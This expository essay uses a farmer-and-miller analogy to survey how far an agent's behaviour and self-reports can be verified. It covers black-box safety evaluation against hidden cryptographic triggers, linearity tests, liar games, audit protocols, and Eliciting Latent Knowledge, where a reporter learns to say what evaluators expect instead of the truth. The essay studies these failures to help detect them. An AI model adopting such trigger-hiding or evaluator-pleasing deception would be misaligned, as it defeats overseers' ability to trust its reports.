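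Shieber accepts that the judge's choice of questions is crucial. If she keeps to subjects that the programmers prepared, the transcript looks impressive but proves nothing, and a third person reading it cannot tell that she did. The test convinces only someone who chose the questions herself or trusts the person who did. So when a neighbour shows the farmer a long, reassuring interview with the miller, the farmer has to ask who chose the questions.

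She also needs to know whose answers she is getting. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber turns this into a six-line program that needs almost no storage and no intelligence. It passes two Turing Tests at the same time by forwarding each judge's messages to the other judge.

### What a compact agent can still hide

An agent that passes Shieber's test without forwarding someone else's answers must produce its replies from something much smaller than a complete list. Shieber says this defeats Block's argument but doesn't show that the Turing Test is a sufficient test of intelligence. The result is even further from showing that the agent's reports about itself are true.

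An agent can have a compact inner organisation that the farmer knows nothing about. If the agent passes the test, she learns that it computes its replies somehow, but not which regularity links them. The test therefore doesn't give her anything like the threshold rule, and she still has to sample.

A compact program can still have gaps. A program that keeps its promises in every situation needs only a small addition to make it default in one of them, because twenty yes-or-no facts, or 20 bits, are enough to specify the exception. All 1,048,577 of the millers who default at most once are therefore compact, yet telling them apart can still take a query for every situation. A rule that produces widespread dishonesty can also be short, such as "Always promise to pay, and pay only when defaulting would cost more."

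### Does good behaviour reveal how an agent works?

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, have asked whether behaviour can reveal more than compactness. The agent structure problem is the question of when a system that behaves like an agent must also be organised like one inside. *Agent structure problem*, an introductory page, traces the current version to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* says it isn't yet a conjecture because its main terms lack definitions.

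Its working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a model of the world that it updates from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of different actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose between them. Good performance alone doesn't show that a system has these parts. In a maze without loops, for example, a system that always keeps to the left wall will reach the exit without a model or a plan. So the environments have to be varied enough that simple tricks like this fail.

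Lookup tables like Block's are the standard counterexample, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes two ways to exclude them. The first is to limit the length of the program, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and so grows exponentially with time. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* adds that even the most efficiently encoded table keeps growing with the number of entries. The second is to test the system in a wider range of environments, where a given table will lack the rows it needs. Researchers hope eventually to prove that a system of a certain length that performs well for long enough must have at least a certain degree of agent structure. They have not ruled out that some systems perform perfectly with none.

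Even if they succeed, a proof that the miller has values and makes plans won't tell the farmer what he values.

There is already a theorem about one of the three parts, the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that chooses actions to achieve a given goal. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and fixed probabilities determine what each action leads to. The agent must be competent at goals of up to n steps, meaning that its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

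Their method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. Suppose a maintenance robot can satisfy its instructions either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. If the robot is close to the best possible and starts on the repair, the repair must be at least roughly as likely to succeed as the search. With enough well-chosen pairs, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads to a given result. If n is greater than 1, the error is at most

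|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the agent can handle goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 10%. The error is at most about 0.075 for a result with a probability of one half, and at most about 0.0047 for a result with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The second limit is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about events that rare and still be competent by this definition. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent can only achieve immediate goals, its choices don't determine any useful model of the environment.

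Competence across many long goals is therefore exploitable structure, because a questioner who knows that an agent has it can work out what the agent must know about its environment. Bellot and colleagues' observers could learn less about the two medical treatments because they had only the system's record with ordinary patients, whereas here the questioner chooses the goals. The theorem assumes, though, that someone other than the agent supplies the goal. If the farmer applied it to the miller, she might learn that he knows exactly how much he would gain by keeping her coins, but not whether he intends to keep them.

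*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to assume an agent is competent at every goal in a large world. It proves the more limited result that good performance on a small set of verifiable goals certifies the agent's model for only some of the environment's transitions. For the other transitions, the agent's behaviour constrains the model less, and an observer who tries to reconstruct it may get it wrong.

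### Rare triggers in AI systems

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies the single-exception problem for AI systems. In a *black-box* evaluation, testers see only what a model does, not how it works inside. Srivastava considers a model with an internal condition, or trigger, that switches it from safe to unsafe behaviour. While the trigger is off, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model.

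This need not involve any deceit. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose developers tested it on very few snowy roads, and a customer who lives where it always snows. A low failure rate in testing is a poor guide to this customer's risk, because the trigger, snow, was rare in the tests but is there nearly every day the customer drives.

Srivastava proves that no analysis of the results can reliably estimate the risk in use if testers draw too few cases from such a test set to expect to meet the trigger. A safe model and an unsafe one will usually produce the same results on those cases, so any estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. More tests from the same set help once there are enough to make the trigger likely to appear.

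Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, testers gain nothing by choosing each query in light of earlier answers, as the farmer did when she searched for the miller's threshold. He scatters the trigger over the possible inputs so that every new query has the same small chance of hitting it, however the testers choose. The result is weaker than it may sound, because a trigger scattered this way is on average as rare in use as in testing, and the error he proves unavoidable is correspondingly small.

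Adding a secret makes the difference between testing and use much larger. Suppose the trigger works like a lock, and someone who holds the key can make every input in actual use set it off. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testers without the key and with realistic computing power have almost no chance of telling this model from a safe one. This depends on the testers having no access to the calculation the model uses to recognise a valid input. If they could run it themselves, they could easily construct inputs that set off the trigger.

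Srivastava also proves that testers who can read the model's internals with a probe can estimate the risk if they have enough samples, and that they need more samples if the probe is less accurate. But the comparison with black-box testing is uneven, because he also gives these testers samples from actual use. In the snow example, some of the improvement would come from driving where the customer drives.

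The limits on black-box testing are all worst-case, and he doesn't claim that AI systems typically contain triggers of this kind. He leaves open how much testers can gain by choosing their queries adaptively when a model belongs to a narrower class. For the miller with a threshold, choosing adaptively cut the number of queries from about a million to 21, but the farmer had to know that the miller had a threshold.

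## An agent whose answers must obey known rules

The farmer found the miller's threshold in 21 queries because she could set up situations and watch what he did. Often she can only ask him questions, but if she knows a rule that honest answers must obey, she can use it to check his answers against one another.

Suppose the miller has 20 other suppliers and keeps a private ledger of what he believes he owes each of them, in whole coins. The farmer may name any set of these suppliers and ask whether the miller owes them an odd or an even total. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets, counting the empty one, and the miller could in principle store a separate answer for each, as Block's machine does. But if he answers honestly from the ledger, his answers are connected.

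Let x be the set containing the baker and the cooper, and y the set containing the cooper and the smith. Write x + y for the suppliers who belong to exactly one of the two sets, here the baker and the smith. Adding the totals for x and y counts the cooper's debt twice, which cannot affect whether the sum is odd. So if f is 1 for an odd total and 0 for an even one, and 1 + 1 counts as 0, honest answers satisfy

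f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

A function that obeys this rule for every x and y is *linear*. Each linear function corresponds to one possible set of suppliers to whom he owes an odd amount, so only 2²⁰ of the 2^(1,048,576) possible lists of answers are linear.

### Testing without an answer key

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, used rules like this to test computer programs. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* introduce the problem with the question of why anyone should trust complicated, highly optimized code. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains why the obvious remedies are unsatisfactory. A formal proof that a program is correct is nearly always far more complex than the program, and a second program written to check the first may contain the same mistake.

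The linearity test needs neither.

1. Choose two sets, x and y, at random by tossing a coin for each supplier.
2. Ask for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
3. Pass the miller if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A miller who answers honestly from his ledger always passes. If a miller's answers differ from the closest linear function on a share d of the sets, he fails each test with probability at least d. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) give a short proof in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*.

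1. Write each answer as F(x), which is +1 for "even" and −1 for "odd". The test passes exactly when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1.
2. For each linear function L, written the same way, let c(L) be the share of sets on which F agrees with L minus the share on which it disagrees. The largest of these numbers is 1 − 2d.
3. Any two different linear functions agree on exactly half of the sets, so they act like perpendicular axes. F is the sum of the terms c(L)L, and by a version of Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the c(L) add up to 1.
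4. Substitute this sum for F in the product from step 1 and average over all x and y. The terms that mix different linear functions cancel, which leaves the sum of the c(L)³. The chance of passing is therefore ½ + ½ Σ c(L)³.
5. Since the squares add up to 1, the cubes add up to at most the largest c(L), which is 1 − 2d. The chance of passing is at most ½ + ½(1 − 2d) = 1 − d.

If the miller's answers differ from every linear function on at least 10% of sets, he passes 29 tests with probability at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So 87 queries are enough to catch him at least 95% of the time, and would be enough even if he had 2,000 suppliers. According to *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019), similar tests work for many other kinds of addition on finite sets of values, and the number of queries they need also depends on how large a deviation they must detect, not on the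 number of possible inputs.

The farmer can run the linearity test without the ledger, but it doesn't save her any queries. If she could read the ledger, 29 random comparisons with it would detect a gap rate of 10% with the same confidence.

The theorem also assumes that the miller's answer about each set doesn't depend on what she has already asked. A program she restarts before every query meets this condition, but a miller with a good memory does not, because he can use his answers for x and y to work out what to say about x + y.

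### Correcting the wrong answers

A miller who passes may still lie about a few sets. Suppose he lies whenever the farmer asks about the smith alone. She can ask about a random set, then about the same set with the smith added (or removed, if he was already in it). The two answers add up to the answer for the smith.

Each of these two sets is completely random on its own, so if the miller's answers break the linear rule on at most a fraction ε of sets, both answers follow the rule with probability at least 1 − 2ε, as O'Donnell and Tan show. With ε at 10%, one attempt gives the right value at least 80% of the time. Taking the majority of nine attempts, each with fresh random sets, takes 18 queries and gives the right value at least 98% of the time. The miller could hide the smith's debt only by lying about a large share of all sets.

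This procedure, called self-correction, recovers the value that the linear rule gives. That is what someone using a faulty program wants, but it can mislead someone who wants to predict an agent's actions. Suppose the robot from the previous section pays in every situation but one. If 0 means "pay" and 1 means "keep the coins", the robot follows the linear rule "always 0" with a single exception. Self-correction would almost always return "pay" for the exceptional situation too, but the robot would keep the coins. The linearity test hardly helps, since each test has only about 3 chances in 1,048,576 of including the exception.

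### A second set of books

Suppose the miller forges a second ledger and answers every query from it. His answers are exactly linear, so he passes every test, and self-correction recovers the forged figures. A miller who always says "even" passes too, since his answers fit a ledger with no debts. Consistency checks can show the farmer that the answers fit some ledger, but not that they fit the real one. For this reason, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treats the linearity test as a preliminary step, followed by further tests of whether the linear function is one the tester wants.

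Additional rules are sometimes enough to ensure that consistent answers are also correct. Warmbrand gives the example of a program meant to compute the remainder when a number is divided by R. A program that always prints 0 passes the linearity test, because 0 + 0 = 0. Testers add a second rule, that increasing the input by 1 must increase the remainder by 1 (going back to 0 after R − 1), and the program fails. Only the correct function obeys both rules everywhere. This approach doesn't extend to what the miller owes the smith, because no rule of arithmetic determines that amount.

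The farmer has to compare some of the agent's answers with the real ledger. If his answers are exactly linear, 20 comparisons are enough. She can check each supplier separately, or use any 20 sets of which none is a sum of others. Every other set is a sum of these 20, so if his answers match the ledger on those 20, they match on all 1,048,576. After only 19 matches, one forged ledger would still fit, and its answers would be wrong for half of all sets.

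Different linear functions disagree so often that five random comparisons would expose a forgery with probability 31/32, or about 97%.

The farmer usually can't be sure that the answers are exactly linear. Suppose the linearity test shows only that they are within 10% of some linear function. If that function matches the real ledger, the gap rate is at most 10%. If it doesn't, the gap rate is at least 40%, and six random comparisons would all match with probability below 5%. So she still needs some comparisons, but the consistency checks reduce the number from 29 to 6, which helps if the ledger is hard to access.

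### Twenty questions with a liar

A limit on how often an agent lies is also exploitable structure. Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed a guessing game that shows how useful such a limit is. The miller thinks of a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, and the farmer tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If the miller always tells the truth, the farmer needs 20 questions, one for each binary digit. In the Rényi–Ulam game, the miller may lie up to an agreed number of times.

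Suppose he may lie once. If the farmer asks q questions, each number could produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each question he might lie about. No sequence may fit two numbers, and there are only 2^q sequences, so she needs

2²⁰ × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

With 24 questions this fails, because 25 is more than 2⁴ = 16. With 25 questions it holds, because 26 is less than 2⁵ = 32. (The answer for a round million numbers is also 25.)

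She can succeed with 25 questions. She numbers them from 1 to 25 and uses questions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as checks. The other 20 ask for the binary digits of the miller's number. Every question number is a sum of some of the check numbers, such as 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. Check 4 asks whether the digits in the questions whose sums include 4 contain an odd number of 1s, and the other checks work the same way. At the end she recalculates each check from the digits he gave her. If checks 1, 4 and 8 are wrong and the others are right, he lied in answer 13, and she reverses it. If only one check is wrong, he lied about that check. The simplest alternative, asking all 20 digit questions three times and taking the majority answer to each, would take 60 questions.

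Ronald Rivest and colleagues showed in 1980 that if up to k answers can be lies, the farmer needs roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions to identify one of n possibilities. For a million numbers, that is 20 questions plus a little over four for each permitted lie.

Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018), in *The entropy of lies*, extended this result to cases where some numbers are more likely than others. If the miller picks x with probability μ(x), the best average number of questions is roughly

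H(μ) + k H₂(μ),

where H(μ) is the average of log₂(1/μ(x)), called the *entropy*, and H₂(μ) is the average of log₂ log₂(1/μ(x)). For example, suppose that eight favourite numbers share half of the probability equally and 524,288 others share the rest. H is then 12 and H₂ is about 3.2, so one permitted lie costs about three questions on average, although the formula leaves out smaller terms that may matter in a game this short. The reason for the second term is that by the end the farmer has found out where he lied as well as his number, so the answers have to carry that information too.

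Their strategy uses only questions such as "Is your number below 500?". If the number is 300 and the miller says no, the farmer then asks about values above 500, and every honest answer is "yes". If his earlier answer were true, the chance of r such answers in a row would be only about 1 in 2^r. When she sees a suspiciously long run, she repeats the earlier question 2k + 1 times, takes the majority answer and continues from there.

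If the farmer's limit on the number of lies is too low, she can be confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the miller lies twice when the farmer has planned for one lie. For four out of five pairs of questions he might lie about, the pattern of failed checks points to a third answer, which was honest. She reverses it and gets the wrong number, with no sign of a problem.

If he can lie without limit, more questions don't help, because he can pick a different number and answer every question as if he had chosen that one. She could also limit the share of his answers that are lies, and Dagan and colleagues list how large that share can be.

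- If she must write all her questions in advance, she can find the number as long as at most a quarter of the answers are lies.
- If she can choose each question after hearing the previous answers, the share must be below a third.
- If the limit holds at every point in the conversation and not just at the end, it can be anything below a half.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than lies that the miller chooses. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 38 questions are enough to find one number among a million with high probability, according to a formula by Rényi for long games.

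The farmer can't learn the limit from the answers. She can infer a minimum number of lies from contradictions, but answers that don't contradict each other could include any number of lies. She needs some other reason to think the miller will lie at most once, such as a witness who would expose him if he lied more often.

### Proving a performance figure to an auditor

In Shieber's version of an interactive proof, a judge questions a machine. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses interactive proofs to check claims about an AI model's performance. The model's owner, the *prover*, makes a claim such as "95% of its answers are correct" and does most of the work of supporting it. The *verifier* is an auditor who doesn't trust the owner. "Proximity" means that the auditor learns only that the figure is approximately right.

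The set-up uses these quantities:

- D is the distribution from which the inputs come, such as the questions that customers ask.
- f(x) is 1 if the model's response to input x meets the chosen criterion and 0 if it doesn't.
- μ is the true average of f over D, and σ is the average that the owner claims.
- ε_c is the error the auditor tolerates. If μ and σ differ by at most ε_c, an honest owner must pass with probability at least 2/3.
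- ε_f is the error she has to catch. If they differ by more than ε_f, every owner must fail with probability at least 2/3, even one with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of D and f.
- w = ε_f − ε_c is the width of the range in between, where the method guarantees nothing.

The parties can reduce the error probabilities by using more samples and checks. If the owner claims 95%, and the auditor tolerates an error of 1 percentage point but wants to catch errors above 5 points, then w is 4 points.

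1. The auditor draws 18,445 inputs at random and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports for each whether the response was correct.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these reports is more than 3 points from 95%.
4. She picks 299 of the reports at random, evaluates those responses herself and rejects the claim if any report is wrong.

Suppose the claim is off by more than 5 points. With at least 95% probability, the true average in the sample is within 1 point of μ, so it is more than 4 points from the claim. To pass step 3, the owner must report an average within 3 points of the claim, so more than 1% of the reports must be false. The chance that 299 random checks miss all of them is below 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. A claim this far off therefore passes at most 10% of the time, and the auditor does about a sixtieth as many evaluations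 as the owner.

In general, the auditor's evaluations grow in proportion to 1/w and the owner's in proportion to 1/w², so halving w doubles her work and quadruples the owner's. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on these rates by more than constant factors. To prove this for the auditor, they start with a model whose owner has made a true claim, then change f on a small random share of inputs, just enough to make the claim false. A dishonest owner can keep answering as if nothing had changed, so the auditor notices only if she evaluates one of the changed inputs. She needs about 1/w evaluations to have a good chance of doing so.

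Even with the owner's help, the auditor needs a number of samples proportional to 1/w² if the inputs have to come from real users, unless the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a public program generates the inputs from random numbers, she needs only about 1/w samples. The parties can take the random numbers from a future lottery draw so that neither can choose convenient ones. Any number of auditors can then reuse the owner's work.

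The saving disappears for the claim the farmer would care about most, that an agent has no gaps at all. An auditor working alone can test a claimed gap rate of zero with a number of samples proportional to 1/w, as the farmer did with her 2,995 queries. The owner's help therefore can't reduce the order of magnitude of that number.

The method assumes that the owner fixes the model before learning the audit inputs and that the auditor can query that same model. The proof doesn't cover an owner who can swap in a better-behaved model for the audit, and any later update requires a new certificate. A certificate based on generated inputs covers only those inputs. If the probability of any event can differ by up to τ between generated and real inputs, the certified rate may be off by a further τ in real use, and the protocol doesn't measure τ.

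The certificate concerns a performance figure, and a model can perform well without being sincere about its aims. Couteau and colleagues also describe a proof system by Orr Paradise and others that checks whether a model's probability estimates are approximately consistent with some joint distribution. That distribution need not be the true one, so false estimates can still pass if they are consistent with each other.

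In principle, the parties could define f(x) as 1 when the model's statement about itself matches its internal state, which would make the certified figure one minus the gap rate. But someone would have to read the internal state in every case they evaluate, and the owner and auditor would have to agree on the readings. Couteau and colleagues prove that if the two parties' yes-or-no evaluations may differ on a share ρ of inputs, no protocol can certify the owner's figure when w is below 2ρ. So if the two parties' probes could disagree in 5% of cases, the auditor couldn't certify a gap rate with w below 10 percentage points, however many queries she made.

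## A reporter that says what the questioner expects

A miller who keeps a forged ledger has to invent its figures, and someone may expose him by comparing it with the real one. He runs less risk if he works out what the farmer would conclude from everything she can see, and tells her that. He reports the baker's debt correctly if she has seen the baker's bill, and reports whatever she would guess about the smith if she has no way of finding out. The answers she can check are then all true, and the others match what she already believes.

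An AI system could learn to answer this way without intending to deceive anyone if its training rewarded answers that people accepted. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a system to report what it knows instead.

### The guarded vault

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a great deal of machinery, which an AI system operates.

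1. A *predictor*, which is a trained neural network, receives the camera images so far and a possible sequence of commands to the machinery. It outputs the video that the camera would record if the system carried out those commands.
2. The system searches through many sequences of commands and rates the predicted videos with a model trained on human judgments.
3. It carries out the sequence whose video gets the best rating.

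Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the video. But a sequence that replaces the diamond with a glass copy, or feeds the camera a recording, also produces a video that appears to show the diamond on its pedestal. The search may select that sequence because its rating is high.

The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict such a video correctly. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal activity to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" is enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understands how the theft would work. Installing more cameras might also help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera.

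The developers train the reporter on situations that people fully understand. For example, they let a weak AI system operate the machinery, so that any tampering is obvious. People label what happened, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The developers hope it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated for people to label.

### Two reporters with the same record

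Two different reporters would match the labels. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The *simulator* uses only the commands and the predicted video, and reports what a person would conclude from them.

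| What happens | What the video shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Can the questioner check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple plan keeps the diamond safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | A crooked photograph | No | No | Yes |
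| A complicated plan keeps the diamond safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| A complicated plan swaps it for a perfect copy | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

The video is the same for the simple plan, the complicated plan that works and the swap. The questioner can check the simple plan only because she can follow the commands.

Both reporters answer every checkable question correctly, so more questions of this kind don't help her tell them apart. If she starts out thinking each is equally likely, she should still think so after a million correct answers, because either reporter would have given all of them.

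Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong because people overlooked the same kind of clue each time. The translator matches 9,950 labels, while a simulator that has learned what people overlook matches all 10,000, so training that rewards matches favours the simulator.

### Translating between two models of the world

Paul Christiano has also written the two kinds of answer as formulas. A person's model of the world contains a set of possible histories s, a probability P for each, and a function O that gives what she would observe in each history. Let ω be what she actually observes, here the commands and the video, and let Answer(q, ·) turn a probability distribution over her histories into an answer to the question q. The simulator's answer is

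Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The AI system has its own histories s′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′. Its histories might describe the positions of particles and contain no diamonds or thieves. Let c be a function that translates each of its histories into one of hers. The honest answer is

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))),

where c carries the probability of each history over to its translation.

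For example, suppose the person assigns a probability of 98% to the diamond staying in place, 1.9% to a thief visibly taking it, and 0.1% to a thief taking it and faking the video. When the video shows the diamond, she rules out the visible theft, which leaves a probability of 98/98.1, or about 99.9%, that the diamond is there, so the simulator answers "yes". But the AI system detects that one of the commands exploits a fault in the camera's software and puts the probability of theft at 97%, so the honest answer is "no".

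The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the work on the vault. *ARC's first technical report* describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. The simulator's formula doesn't contain c, so a system can learn to simulate a person without learning to translate.

Even a good translation can leave out something important. If the AI system's plan relies on tiny machines that the questioner has no concept of, c has to omit them. This may matter less than it seems, because she can still ask about consequences she does have concepts for, such as whether people will remain in control of the vault.

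A more serious objection is that the predictor may have no belief that corresponds to the question. It only has to predict video, and once a recording is playing to the camera, the images are the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond. The predictor may therefore never compute whether he does, which would leave the reporter with nothing to translate. But the predictor does have to represent the recording, so "Is the camera showing what is happening in the room?" still has an honest answer, and that answer would be enough to reject the plan.

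The network may also represent beliefs that are not its own, such as what a thief and a guard each think, in order to predict what they will do. In ordinary cases the guard is right about the diamond, so a reporter that reads off the guard's belief would match the labels as well as one that reads off the network's own. Other beliefs may be only implicit in the network, so the reporter would have to infer them. A reporter that is good at plausible inference might make up a belief when it can't find the real one.

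Christiano and colleagues have no definition of knowledge that would settle every such case, so they restrict the problem to clear ones. In these, the question is about something concrete, and the system predicts better because some feature of its computation tracks the fact. By this standard, a predictor knows about the tampering if it predicts the faked video correctly because it represents the tampering. The restriction is reasonable for the vault, but it excludes much of what a questioner might want to ask. Christiano and colleagues deliberately choose questions about the outside world over questions about what the system is trying to do, and a reporter that was honest about diamonds wouldn't necessarily help a questioner learn the system's aims.

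### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues drew the problem as a *causal influence diagram*. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts, squares for decisions and diamond shapes for rewards. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides, and the other arrows show what influences what. Their own examples include a weather reporter and a system that judges whether computer code is correct. For the vault, the diagram would contain these variables:

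- Y is whether the diamond is there. It influences M, the video.
- Q is the question. Arrows run from M and Q to D, the reporter's answer.
- E is the answer that the evaluator considers correct. An arrow runs from M to E.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

The truth affects the reward only through the video unless the evaluator can open the vault, in which case another arrow runs from Y to E.

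The paper represents a new situation, such as a new kind of plan, as a change in the probabilities of some of the variables. An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. As before, an honest answer is the one the agent finds most probable. This definition assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it directly observes. With these assumptions, Friedl and colleagues set aside the problem of finding c. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

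If the evaluator always knows the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. A football referee, for example, might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he earns a reward for every call that an infallible video check confirms, he does best by following the linesmen, which means saying what he believes. If a sufficiently capable agent's observations settle the answer completely, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

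An evaluator's mistakes can undo this if the agent can learn to predict them. If her verdict is wrong at random 10% of the time, a true answer still matches it 90% of the time, so honesty still earns the most reward. But if she always overlooks a certain kind of reflection on the glass, and the agent can learn this, it earns the most by giving her mistaken answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that highly capable agents have nearly correct models of their environment. That theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward and the best answer depends on the circumstances.

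Their impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no such mistakes in training, and it doesn't require the assumptions about the environment. The proof is as follows.

1. Consider two goals an agent might have, to give the most probable true answer or to match the evaluator's verdict.
2. In every training situation, the most probable truth is also the evaluator's most probable verdict, so the same answers are best for both goals. This step assumes that the evaluator is reliable throughout training.
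3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator gets the answer wrong, and the two goals require different answers. This step assumes that training leaves out at least one such situation.
4. Imagine an agent with a correct model of the world that tries to match the evaluator everywhere. By step 2, it earns the highest possible reward in training.
5. The training method is *indifferent*, which means that it may produce any agent that earns the highest reward in training. It may therefore produce this one.

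The agent in step 4 is the simulator from the vault, although the evaluator it imitates need not be human.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution must provide a reason to expect training to favour the honest agent over a simulator with the same record.

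According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This claim is broader than the theorem. Developers might base rewards only on answers and still tend to get honest agents because of how neural networks learn. If they had good evidence of this tendency, the method would not be indifferent, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

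Under the conditions in the proof, the theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest reporter. It leaves open whether developers can train one, since an indifferent method may also produce the direct translator. Even a method that produced an honest reporter 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem.

The argument also leaves open whether anyone can detect a dishonest reporter, because it concerns what training may produce and not what tests might find afterwards. Step 2 implies that a tester who uses the training situations and relies on the same evaluator will get the same answers from both agents. To expose the simulator, she needs a situation in which the evaluator would be wrong, and she needs to know the truth about it. A single query can then be enough.

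### Looking inside the system

Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest that developers could base their feedback on the system's internals, which the theorem does not rule out. There is some evidence that this could work. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found that probes could usually recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones.

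However, the reporter in the vault already reads the predictor's internals and can still become a simulator, because those internals also contain the predicted video. A probe trained on human labels has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it too could become either a translator or a simulator. Developers need some way to distinguish what the predictor represents as true from what it represents a person as believing.

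### Preferring simpler or faster reporters

Developers could also try to make training favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues examine several ways of doing this. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that would work however capable AI systems become. A method they reject might therefore still work in practice.

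One option is to penalize complicated reporters. A simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while a translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's model. But the translation may get longer as the predictor gets larger. Suppose a human model takes 10 million bits to describe. The translation might take 1 million bits for a small predictor and 100 million for a large one that represents the world in terms of atoms or fields. For the large predictor, a complexity penalty would favour the simulator.

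Another proposal is to penalize slow reporters, since the simulator has to work out a person's conclusions afresh, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Again, this advantage could disappear if the predictor is so large that looking things up takes longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one about complexity, because they think training questions that are hard enough to reason about might keep the translator faster.

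A third idea is to make honesty more likely by having the reporter use only early stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor has to determine that a thief takes the diamond before it can predict the final video. This can fail if the thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the camera is disabled, it's certain that people will see a diamond, so a reporter that gives the quickest acceptable answer can output "yes" before the predictor has determined whether the theft happens.

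Developers could also compare answers across situations. Suppose a thief puts a painted screen in front of the camera in two nearly identical plans, and the screen later tears in only one. A simulator reports tampering only where people can see the tear, and that inconsistency looks suspicious. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a related strategy using pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in only one. A simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward by basing its answer on any hidden detail, even one unrelated to the diamond.

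A reporter could likewise learn to satisfy whatever consistency checks people apply, as the miller does when he answers everything from one forged ledger. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that finding a consistent false story might take more computation than answering honestly.

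The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out any of these proposals, because each would make training favour some agents over others with the same record. But this helps only if the developers have reason to think training would favour the translator over the simulator.

### Learning the answer another way

The remaining proposals make more answers checkable. A person could operate the vault herself and try to fool observers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could discover. She exploits one, and the observers consider three others and conclude that all is well. She knows what happened, so she can label the case correctly, and a reporter that imitates the observers gets it wrong. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right. That reporter would still miss a theft that exploits a physical principle nobody has discovered.

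AI assistants could teach people more of what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues object that this might take far more computation than training the predictor, and that the predictor's best model of the world might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond". In terms of the theorem, improvements like these enlarge the set of situations in which the evaluator is reliable. But if she is unreliable in even one situation that training leaves out, an indifferent method may still produce a simulator.

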